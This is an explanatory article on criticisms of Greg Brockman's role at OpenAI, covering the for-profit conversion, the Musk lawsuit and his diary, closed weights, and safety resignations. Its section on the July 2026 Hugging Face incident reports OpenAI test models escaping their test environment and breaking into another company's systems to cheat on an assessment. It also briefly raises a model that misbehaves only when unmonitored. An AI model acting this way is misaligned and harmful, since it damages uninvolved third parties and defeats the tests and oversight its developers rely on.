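# Criticisms of Greg Brockman's approach to AI safety and OpenAI's mission

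## Who is Greg Brockman, and which of OpenAI's decisions is Brockman responsible for?

Greg Brockman is an American software engineer who co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2015 and is now its president. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory with the stated aim of developing artificial intelligence to benefit everyone. It has since become one of the largest AI businesses in the world.

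Brockman's critics make three main charges: that he helped turn the nonprofit into a profit-seeking company despite its promises, that he put shipping products ahead of safety, and that he spends personal money on politics that weakens AI regulation. Each charge depends on an assumption about what Brockman had the power to decide at the time, and his power has risen and fallen considerably over eleven years.

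### From Stripe to OpenAI

Brockman grew up in North Dakota, studied at Harvard and then MIT, and dropped out in 2010 to join Stripe, an online payments start-up. He was its fourth employee and first chief technology officer, according to Goldman's Fortune profile, *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (2025). While there, he ran a weekly reading group on AI safety and AI's long-term future, as he recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026). When he decided to leave in 2015, Stripe's co-founder Patrick Collison sent him to Sam Altman, then president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, half hoping that Altman would persuade him to stay. Altman was also considering an AI venture.

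The two launched OpenAI that December with the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. Brockman, Sutskever and "the OpenAI team" signed the founding announcement, which described a nonprofit whose work would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (reproduced in Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*). Although Brockman signed this promise, he told Stratechery that the nonprofit form was Altman's proposal, and that he still thinks it made sense as a starting point.

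Brockman became OpenAI's chief technology officer. Goldman writes that Brockman "essentially served" as the lab's chief executive in the early years, because Altman was still running Y Combinator. Altman became chief executive in 2019. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told TechCrunch at the time that Sutskever and Brockman led on research and technology, "with Sam helping out on other aspects of management". By that July, Fortune (2019) was describing Brockman as OpenAI's chairman. He later also became president, and he held both positions in November 2023.

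Brockman also kept writing code, and part of his role in OpenAI's commercial turn was hands-on engineering. A former engineer told Goldman that in 2020, when OpenAI needed to prove it could be a viable business, Brockman "basically hacked together the first API one weekend". The API (application programming interface), which lets outside developers build OpenAI's models into their own software, was the company's first commercial product.

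### The mission, the Charter and the legal structure

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Critics often quote that Charter. In it, OpenAI accepts a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. It also commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other developers to adopt that research.

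The most unusual promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. OpenAI named no outside judge of which rivals qualify and left the details to case-by-case agreements, so a breach would be hard to prove. In the same document, OpenAI also argues for building fast. It says it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", a line that defenders of Brockman's desire for bigger models and more computing power can fairly cite.

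OpenAI's later statements of purpose say less about these points. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the wording year by year and found that the 2024 version had been cut to one sentence that did not mention safety. Altman (2026) restated the mission in *Our principles*. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding, but he did not repeat the promise to stop competing. Altman alone signed that text, so it would be a mistake to quote it as Brockman's.

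The legal structure changed twice:

- December 2015: OpenAI starts as a nonprofit.
- March 2019: OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Its profits are "capped", which for the first round of investors meant a return of at most 100 times their stake, as Vice reported.
- October 2025: the subsidiary becomes a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control and holds 26% of the shares.

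According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation now appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Investors and employees hold ordinary stock that rises in proportion to the company's value, so their returns are no longer capped. OpenAI negotiated the change with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for nearly a year, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the nonprofit's continuing control as one of the terms.

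Brockman and Sutskever signed the 2015 and 2019 announcements for OpenAI. The 2025 announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, came from the board's chair, Bret Taylor (2025). Goldman writes that Brockman "reportedly helped shape" the 2025 restructuring behind the scenes, which is much weaker evidence than a signature.

### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board had six members on the morning of Friday 17 November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The others were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Helen Toner, who worked on emerging technology and security at Georgetown University.

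Brockman posted a timeline of the day Altman was fired, which Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* printed in full. At noon, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. At 12:19, Sutskever texted Brockman to ask for a quick call, where Brockman learned that the board was removing him as a director but considered him "vital to the company" and wanted him to keep his job. Giles (2023) reported that evening in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* that Brockman had quit within hours.

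After pressure from investors and employees, Altman returned within days, and Brockman returned with him as president. In OpenAI's messages announcing the return, Altman wrote that "Greg and I are partners in running this company" and admitted that they had never worked out how to show this on the org chart. Brockman did not get his board seat back. The new board consisted of Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were no longer members.

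Accounts of the cause differ. Brockman told Stratechery in 2026 that "interpersonal tensions" had built up and that the leadership had not dealt with them early enough. He saw no "direct causal link" between ChatGPT's success and the conflict, but said that everyone at OpenAI feels the stakes more as the technology advances.

Critics see a contest over OpenAI's purpose that the directors most concerned with safety lost. In *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) attributes the split to friction between the company's nonprofit roots and its turn to business. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites the journalist Kara Swisher, who placed Altman and Brockman in one camp and Sutskever and Toner in the other, and notes that people with backgrounds in technology and business replaced mostly technical and academic directors. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had been leading OpenAI's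 "Superalignment" team together, both left the company in May 2024. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

Nobody disputes who lost a board seat, but the motive is harder to establish. D'Angelo was among the directors on the call that dismissed Altman, and he stayed on the board. Sutskever, according to OpenAI, signed the petition to reinstate Altman and Brockman. Some evidence also supports Brockman's talk of personal friction. Goldman, drawing on a 2025 book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Sutskever had emailed the board a memo about Brockman's "alleged bullying" before the firing. Sutskever confirmed under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the memo existed. OpenAI told Goldman that the claims were untrue and that an independent review had found Altman and Brockman to be the right leaders. If the memo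 was as Hagey describes it, it concerned how Brockman treated colleagues and does not itself support the charge about safety.

### Leave, return and the powers of 2026

Brockman went on leave in August 2024, writing that it was his first time to relax since co-founding OpenAI. News outlets reported that he and Altman had agreed on the break because his demanding style was causing tension within teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that Brockman made the decision himself and had told the whole company he would return.

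He returned that November to lead a new group called Scaling, which secures and manages the computing power OpenAI needs to train and run its models. Two months later OpenAI announced Stargate, a joint venture with Oracle and SoftBank to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years. Peter Hoeschele, who heads the Stargate team, reports to Brockman. According to Goldman's figures, by November 2025 OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing capacity while taking in about $13 billion a year.

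Brockman's responsibilities grew again in July 2026, when he took over the ChatGPT product business from Fidji Simo, one of OpenAI's top executives (PYMNTS, *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure*, 2026). Simo had stepped down because of a chronic illness (Ray, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness*, 2026). Other senior people left in the following weeks. In *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, an August episode of The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, the speakers said Brockman controlled all four arms of the company, including the coding tool Codex and the enterprise and consumer businesses. They said Altman was concentrating on the planned stock-market listing and the company's general direction.

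Brockman's authority extends to the jobs of senior colleagues. In August he called Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. When reporters asked about the turnover, he said, "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant".

His formal position is more modest. Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart for The Information dated July 2026, lists him as reporting to Altman and spending most of his time writing code. The claim about code does not fit well with other reporting from that summer, and Brockman told Stratechery that he had learned to lead without his hands on the keyboard. OpenAI lists Altman but not Brockman on the Foundation's board, so Brockman no longer has the vote he had in 2023 on the body that governs OpenAI, although in 2026 he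 runs far more of the business.

### Telling Brockman's acts from the company's

Some complaints about OpenAI concern Brockman's own words or acts. For instance, he and his wife pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. He reportedly will not complete the pledge (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Neither OpenAI nor Altman made the pledge, so critics who object to it can address Brockman directly.

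Brockman shared other decisions with Altman and others, such as the capped-profit subsidiary of March 2019. The board decided on it, Altman ran it as chief executive, and Brockman and Sutskever signed the announcement. Brockman is responsible for his part, but his signature does not show how hard he pushed for the change or whether he had doubts. Establishing that would require private records or testimony.

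Critics also attribute company decisions to its leaders without evidence of who made them. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other teams. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* pointed out that this came a few weeks before Brockman conceded in writing that the company had misjudged its models, but did not say who ordered the change. Brockman was president and had just taken over the product business, so he may well have had a say, but that is an inference from his job title.

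How confidently a decision can be attributed to Brockman depends on its date. OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round while he was on leave in 2024. A spokesperson said he kept in touch with the company during that time, but it would be a stretch to attribute the deal to him. A product decision from August 2026 is much easier to attribute to him.

Much of the best-known criticism does not name Brockman. In a 2024 interview reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez, Toner said that Altman had misled the board "on multiple occasions" about safety processes and had not told it about the launch of ChatGPT. One could make a version of the same complaint about Brockman, who was also a director and has described to Stratechery how he thought about the launch beforehand.

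Safety researchers have also often written about OpenAI's "leadership" in general terms. In 2022 Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, argued on the forum LessWrong that people were wrong to think OpenAI's leaders dismissed the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Several commenters disagreed sharply. One granted that some people at OpenAI had their priorities straight but saw little evidence that its leaders did. None of this singled out Brockman, and it applies to him only because he was one of those leaders.

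Critics have some reason to treat Brockman and Altman together. Altman has described the two of them as partners, and an unnamed Washington technology consultant, relying on friends who had worked at OpenAI, told Goldman that Brockman is his own person but "does not go sideways with Sam on company strategy". Even if those friends were right, Brockman would have supported Altman's decisions without necessarily originating them.

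## Did Brockman help OpenAI abandon its nonprofit promises and its openness?

A lawsuit by Elon Musk has made public much of what Brockman wanted, and what he told people, before OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and the company, accusing them of stealing a charity. His lawyers obtained the journal Brockman kept in 2017, while the founders were arguing over money and control.

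Musk claims that the conversion was illegal, that Brockman deceived him, and that OpenAI betrayed its mission. Some of these claims could be true and others false. For instance, Brockman could have been less than frank with Musk about a change that was lawful and good for the mission.

### The 2017 negotiations

Both sides agree that by 2017 the founders doubted that donations alone could pay for building AGI. OpenAI had announced at its launch that donors had committed $1 billion, but it received only about $133.2 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020, according to its motion asking the court to rule without a trial (OpenAI, 2025).

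OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives the fullest account of what came next, setting Musk's quotations beside longer extracts from Brockman's notes. OpenAI is a defendant and chose the extracts, although some of them reflect badly on it. On a call in September 2017, Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into something "essentially philanthropic" that was also a "B-corp or C-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation or an ordinary company. Musk's court filing quoted the philanthropic part but left out the mention of corporations. He also said the nonprofit should survive "in some form", and soon afterwards he set up a public benefit corporation for OpenAI.

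The talks broke down over who would be in charge. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted majority ownership and full control. He said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and when the others raised succession, he talked about his children controlling AGI. On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, in a message OpenAI later published. He objected that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", when the point of OpenAI was to avoid an AGI dictatorship. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

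Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", and Brockman gave similar assurances, according to Finviz's *The Idea Of Elon Musk 'Under Oath' Excites Sam Altman* (2026). At least one of Brockman's assurances came through Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison to OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that she told Musk in an email that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure".

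In early October Zilis relayed what Musk would accept as a commitment: two more board seats for him, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and a non-solicitation agreement. They considered but never accepted these terms. They doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money and worried that Musk would start a competitor anyway. A few weeks later Musk began pressing them to merge OpenAI into Tesla.

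On 6 November Brockman ranked the remaining options, putting a b-corp with a suitable control structure first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to do "our own thing" third. Musk resigned from the board the following February. According to OpenAI, he encouraged the others to find their own way to raise billions and said they had no chance of succeeding without the money.

OpenAI is right that Musk was open to a for-profit company. But in September he accepted one that he expected to control, which does not mean he agreed to one without him.

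### What Brockman wrote

The most quoted line in the journal is "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Press reports of the trial agree that Brockman wrote it in 2017. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) places it just days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Musk's lawyers presented it as evidence that Brockman cared more about getting rich than about the mission.

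Brockman has not denied the financial motive. In pre-trial testimony he agreed that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation and that "it definitely mattered" to him, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). At trial he said his financial interests came second to OpenAI's mission and still do. Tom's Hardware pointed out that OpenAI's published rebuttal omits the journal passage. In that passage, Brockman also called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself whether Musk was the leader he would pick. He was thinking about both control and his own wealth, and the journal does not show which mattered more to him.

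The other two passages come from the notes dated 6 November 2017. In one, Brockman wrote of Musk that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "to convert to a b-corp without him", which would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk reads this as a confession in advance, since OpenAI created a for-profit company without him sixteen months later. Brockman testified that he had been thinking about voting Musk off the board. He said this would have served the mission, but it would have been "hard to look at yourself in the mirror", according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot*.

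The surrounding notes give that explanation some support. Brockman wrote in them that "the true answer is that we want him out" and that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out". They did not remove Musk. But Brockman's explanation is incomplete, because the sentence mentions converting the company as well as losing Musk. The sentence is also about a wrong done to Musk, and Brockman did not address there whether conversion would wrong the public, whom the charity existed to serve.

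People misreport the third passage most often. Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He was giving a reason not to make the commitment, but The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reported that he had called the commitment "a lie". OpenAI says he and Sutskever turned down Musk's October terms because they thought it would be deceptive to accept them and then convert. "No one ever lied to Elon," the company wrote. Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to Xu Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*.

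Brockman has the stronger case on the narrow question of whether he made a promise. Zilis reported what Brockman would like, which is less than a pledge, and Musk's October demand for a formal commitment suggests that Musk did not think he already had one.

A few lines further down, Brockman raised the wider question of candour in a remark that is much harder to explain. He imagined a fight over conversion and predicted that Musk would "correctly" complain that "we weren't honest with him in the end", because he and Sutskever still hoped for a for-profit, "just without him". OpenAI replies that the preference for a b-corp was no secret and that Brockman and Sutskever had discussed it with Zilis. By the company's own account, however, that conversation was about a b-corp with Musk. Brockman was worried about the version without him, and there is little sign that anyone told Musk about that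 in 2017.

Any concealment had ended by March 2019, when Altman sent Musk a draft of the press release announcing the for-profit subsidiary. Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the subsidiary.

### Brockman's stake

On 4 May 2026 Brockman told the court that his share of OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had not invested any of his own money, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). His stake is about 3.5% of the company, which is valued at $852 billion. He received a significant stake when OpenAI set up the for-profit arm in 2019 and moved assets into it from the nonprofit, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

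Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, returned to the journal and asked why, if $1 billion had been the goal, Brockman had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Brockman defended the stake as the product of "blood, sweat, and tears". Musk's side also relied on OpenAI's founding documents, which The Information reported describe an organisation "not organized for the private gain of any person".

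A nonprofit can pay its staff and own a company whose employees hold shares, so Brockman's wealth does not by itself prove that anyone broke that rule. The Foundation has also become rich, with a 26% stake worth roughly $130 billion at the restructuring and about $200 billion by the time of the trial, according to Quartz (2026). Still, Brockman helped make the decision that produced his fortune. Altman has said publicly that he owns no stake in OpenAI, so the case for a financial motive behind the conversion is stronger against Brockman than against Altman.

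### The lawsuit and its outcome

By the time the case reached a jury, the two claims that mattered were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The first means using donated money for something other than the purpose the donor attached to it. The second means keeping a benefit that, in fairness, belongs to someone else.

In 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while Musk's lawsuit was pending, because whether a charitable trust existed was still "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she sent the case to trial. She rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk could not sue because his money had come through donor-advised funds and Y Combinator, and she cited the Zilis email and Brockman's "lie" note in allowing the fraud claims to continue. Such a ruling means only that a jury could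 reasonably side with Musk.

No jury decided whether Brockman had deceived Musk, because Musk dropped the fraud claims days before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). The journal remained as evidence about motive in a case that no longer depended on whether Brockman had lied.

On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors found that Musk had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, which put him outside the three-year limit, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).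 Gonzalez Rogers said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026).

The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form that the jury answered only the questions about timing and never reached the allegations themselves. OpenAI won, but no court approved its conversion. No one found Musk's allegations to be true either, though he wrote afterwards that the verdict was merely about "WHEN they did it". He announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, where he would have to overturn the finding on timing before a court could consider the allegations.

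Musk's own interests matter too. He launched a rival company, xAI, in 2023, and OpenAI turned down his unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. In court he conceded that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models. Two days before the trial he texted Brockman about a settlement. When Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". Musk did ask for any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, although a ruling that removed Altman and Brockman would still have helped xAI.

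### Critics with less to gain

Former employees, who unlike Musk did not own a competitor, made a similar objection. In April 2025, when OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control over the business, twelve of them asked to file a brief in Musk's case. One was Jacob Hilton, who had defended OpenAI's leaders on LessWrong three years earlier. They argued that nonprofit control was central to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people like them, who might otherwise have gone elsewhere.

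Several former employees also signed *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter that month to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The letter was less about what Musk had heard in 2017 than about what the public stood to lose. Under the 2019 structure, any profit above the investors' caps belonged to the nonprofit. If AGI proved as valuable as OpenAI's founders had suggested, nearly all of the money would eventually belong to humanity. *Not For Private Gain* asked the attorneys general to protect both the nonprofit's control and its claim on those profits.

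They got continued nonprofit control, which OpenAI announced in May 2025 and the October agreement with the attorneys general confirmed, but they lost the caps on investors' returns. The Foundation now holds a large minority stake instead of a claim to everything above the caps. This is a better deal for the Foundation if OpenAI does fairly well, but a much worse one if OpenAI becomes as rich as its founders imagined.

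Even Musk had earlier testified that capped profits did not violate the agreement to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on it, he said "it depends on how high the cap is", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has had no profit cap since October 2025. The evidence that Brockman shaped that change is thin, so this objection applies to him mainly as a senior executive who stayed and benefited.

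### From open source to open weights

OpenAI's promise of openness was separate from its nonprofit promises, since a nonprofit can keep its research secret. In the 2015 announcement that Brockman signed, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world.

The legal wording was looser, as OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In April 2020 the company amended the certificate to say it would seek to "distribute" the technology instead, which is consistent with selling access to a model.

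The founders had privately qualified the promise within weeks of making it. In January 2016 Sutskever emailed Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Sharing everything was still the right strategy for now, he said, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Brockman co-signed the March 2024 post in which OpenAI published this exchange, so it is fair to treat its reading of "open" as his own. The email weakens Musk's complaint about openness, but it does little to answer researchers who joined, or donors who gave, because of the public promise.

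OpenAI began holding back its language models in February 2019. It withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation and spam, then released it in stages, finishing that November. In 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 through the API that Brockman had helped to build, but did not release the weights, the learned numbers needed to run the model independently. By the release of GPT-4 in 2023, it was no longer publishing the model's size or how it had assembled the training data. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" gave two reasons, safety and "the competitive landscape".

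The first reason is respectable, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are on the internet, and OpenAI had warned in its 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk would rather OpenAI published less. But the Charter did not mention protecting the company from competitors, and critics of the commercial turn have most cause to resent that reason.

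OpenAI has since returned to some of its earlier openness. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2, under a licence that allows commercial use. It did not release their training data, and it kept GPT-5, released two days later, closed. Brockman promoted the open models to reporters as something people could run on their own infrastructure, behind their own firewalls. Altman had acknowledged on Reddit that January that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source.

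### Was there another path?

In 2026, Brockman generally answered these complaints by saying that OpenAI's mission is fixed even as its structure changes, and that no other path would have worked.

The first half is hard to reconcile with what he did in 2017. He and Sutskever turned down a company that could have raised money because they objected to who would control it. On the September call Sutskever had also worried that an ordinary corporation would not be "beholden" to the mission. Both men plainly thought that OpenAI's structure would affect whether AGI benefited everyone. They were right, so critics can fairly ask whether the structures of 2019 and 2025 serve the mission as well as the one they replaced. Besides stating its mission, OpenAI promised in 2015 to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and it has given up that promise.

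The second half is stronger. Musk also believed that OpenAI needed billions, though he later had good reason to say otherwise. Microsoft's first investment, in July 2019, was $1 billion, more than seven times the total donations OpenAI received over five years. After the 2025 restructuring, the company raised $122 billion from Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others. Philanthropists seem very unlikely to have given sums like that.

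But OpenAI needed money less urgently in 2017 than this suggests. Brockman put its needs for 2018 at $150 million at most, and noted that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The case for a for-profit company rested on a forecast about later years, which proved correct for anyone who wanted to train the largest models. Someone who thinks OpenAI should have stayed a smaller laboratory, doing safety research and advising governments, would not accept that it had to train them. The founders rejected that option in the Charter, and no one can now test how it would have turned out.

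Even on Brockman's assumptions, the need for capital justifies less than he uses it to justify. It explains why OpenAI had to offer investors a return. It does not show that OpenAI had to remove the caps on returns, since Microsoft invested while they were in place, though investors might well have refused to put in $122 billion on the old terms. The need for capital also hardly explains the size of Brockman's own stake. OpenAI did need to offer shares to compete for researchers, but Altman ran the company without owning any.

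## Has Brockman put shipping products ahead of safety?

Brockman has long argued that releasing AI systems early is part of making them safe. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company releases successively stronger systems and corrects problems as use reveals them, instead of holding systems back until it judges them safe. Ben Thompson, who interviewed Brockman for Stratechery, called him "a very vocal proponent" of getting things into the world and reacting to the evidence, and Brockman did not object.

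### The case for releasing early

Part of the argument is that a laboratory can test only for the problems it has thought of, while millions of users will run into others. The other part is that society should cope better with a series of modest changes than with one enormous change. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* summed up OpenAI's position in 2024 as getting the technology to many people so that they would get used to it and expose its flaws quickly. In a 2023 TED talk, Brockman described the alternative as building something very powerful in secret, working out its safety, switching it on and hoping, and said he did not know how to carry out that plan.

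Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it had been paying about 200 people to try it. Brockman had already seen GPT-4 and did not expect the public to love the older model that ChatGPT ran on. He described this to Stratechery as "my prediction error". If he could be that wrong about his own company's product, it is reasonable to doubt that anyone can foresee an AI system's effects from inside the laboratory that built it.

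But the argument depends on early failures being small, visible and reversible. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the harm is usually limited, users complain, and the company can retrain the model. This would not be true of a model that helped someone release a pathogen, or one that misbehaved only when it detected no monitoring. OpenAI also has to predict roughly what its next model can do in order to keep each step modest, and Brockman's argument starts from the fact that such predictions are unreliable. Frequent surprises increase OpenAI's need to learn from real use, but they also make it harder to assume that the next surprise will be small.

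Miles Brundage accepted the method but thought OpenAI was using it to excuse less caution. He had led a team working on policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for advanced AI before leaving in October 2024, as Meyer reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024). In March 2025, OpenAI published a safety statement that presented its cautious release of GPT-2 as the product of an outdated belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump.

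Brundage, who had worked on that release, objected on X that it had never depended on such a belief. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each step, which was already iterative deployment. He worried that the new version of the story shifted the burden of proof, so that OpenAI would keep shipping unless people with concerns had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

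He was criticizing the company's statement, not Brockman. But anyone who relies on Brockman's argument still has to answer that criticism, because releasing in stages is safer only if the company is willing to stop between stages.

### The resignations of 2024 and the joint reply

Jan Leike made the best-known version of the charge when he resigned in May 2024. His Superalignment team studied how to prevent long-term disaster from AI systems smarter than people. He wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. After Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its work across the company. Leike criticised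 OpenAI and its leadership without singling out Brockman.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI a month before Leike, said in August 2024 that resignations had decimated the staff working to keep a future AGI from causing a catastrophe. Fortune (2024) listed eight people who had left besides Leike and Sutskever, including the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo reportedly also described power concentrating around Altman and Brockman after the board crisis of November 2023, which would make him one of the few critics in 2024 to name Brockman. But that complaint was about who was in charge, and the resignations don't show what Brockman decided, because people leave companies for many reasons.

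Altman and Brockman answered Leike in a note on X that both signed. They agreed that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, according to Axios. They wrote that they did not yet know when their future models would reach OpenAI's safety bar, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". They did not explain why Leike's team had been short of computing power. Because Brockman signed the note, critics can hold him personally to what it says about delays, which they cannot do with most of OpenAI's statements on safety.

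OpenAI had delayed a model before. It finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Brockman reminded Stratechery of this "six-month delay" without giving a reason for it, but said that releasing ChatGPT in the meantime was a way to get the computer infrastructure working first. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it said it had spent six months aligning the model, using lessons from adversarial testing and from ChatGPT.

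This is good evidence that Brockman and his colleagues were once willing to wait. It is a weaker answer to Leike's criticism, which was mainly about the months before he left in 2024. By then ChatGPT had become a huge business with serious competitors, and OpenAI had much more to lose by waiting.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face to get data for cheating on an assessment.

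This happened during testing, so keeping the models from the public for longer would not have prevented it, and in that sense it was not a failure of iterative deployment. But it shows that a model can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's test environment had to work the first time, because repairing its own systems afterwards could not undo a break-in at a company that had never agreed to take part in the experiment.

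Brockman's first public comments treated the incident largely as a sign of progress. At a press event in New York that week, he called it "indicative of just the moment that we're in", as Forlini reported in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). He suggested that models had become good at so many things that it was hard to keep track of any one of them. He said OpenAI was taking the matter "very seriously" and reviewing its whole pipeline, and he argued for giving the same capabilities to people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's post about the incident ended by inviting defenders to apply for access to its models. Some observers wondered whether OpenAI had staged the incident to show off, but Forlini found no evidence of this and noted reports that OpenAI's safety teams were alarmed.

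Brockman had a reasonable point about defenders. Hugging Face first tried to fight off the attack with an American AI model, but the model's safety restrictions made it useless for this, so the company had to use a Chinese open model. But when a reporter asked Brockman whether that worried him, he did not answer directly.

Brockman was more candid in August, when he wrote in *The Defender's Window*, a post on his personal blog, that OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models, as the break-in had made clear. He said OpenAI was strengthening its safety requirements as a result. In most of the post, he advised other companies on how to defend themselves. Much of that advice involved using AI tools such as OpenAI's, although he told readers to evaluate competitors too.

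The admission matters because OpenAI had publicly prepared for this kind of capability. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems, had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. OpenAI responded that it would plan as though each new model could reach the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can write working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or give real help with a complex, stealthy intrusion. If OpenAI was already assuming this much, underestimating the models' abilities can explain only part of what went wrong, and the company had also not built its test environment to match that assumption.

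### The end of the Preparedness team

OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and gave biological and cyber risks separate owners within existing teams. The Next Web pointed out that Brockman's admission came soon afterward, but said the order of events did not prove a connection.

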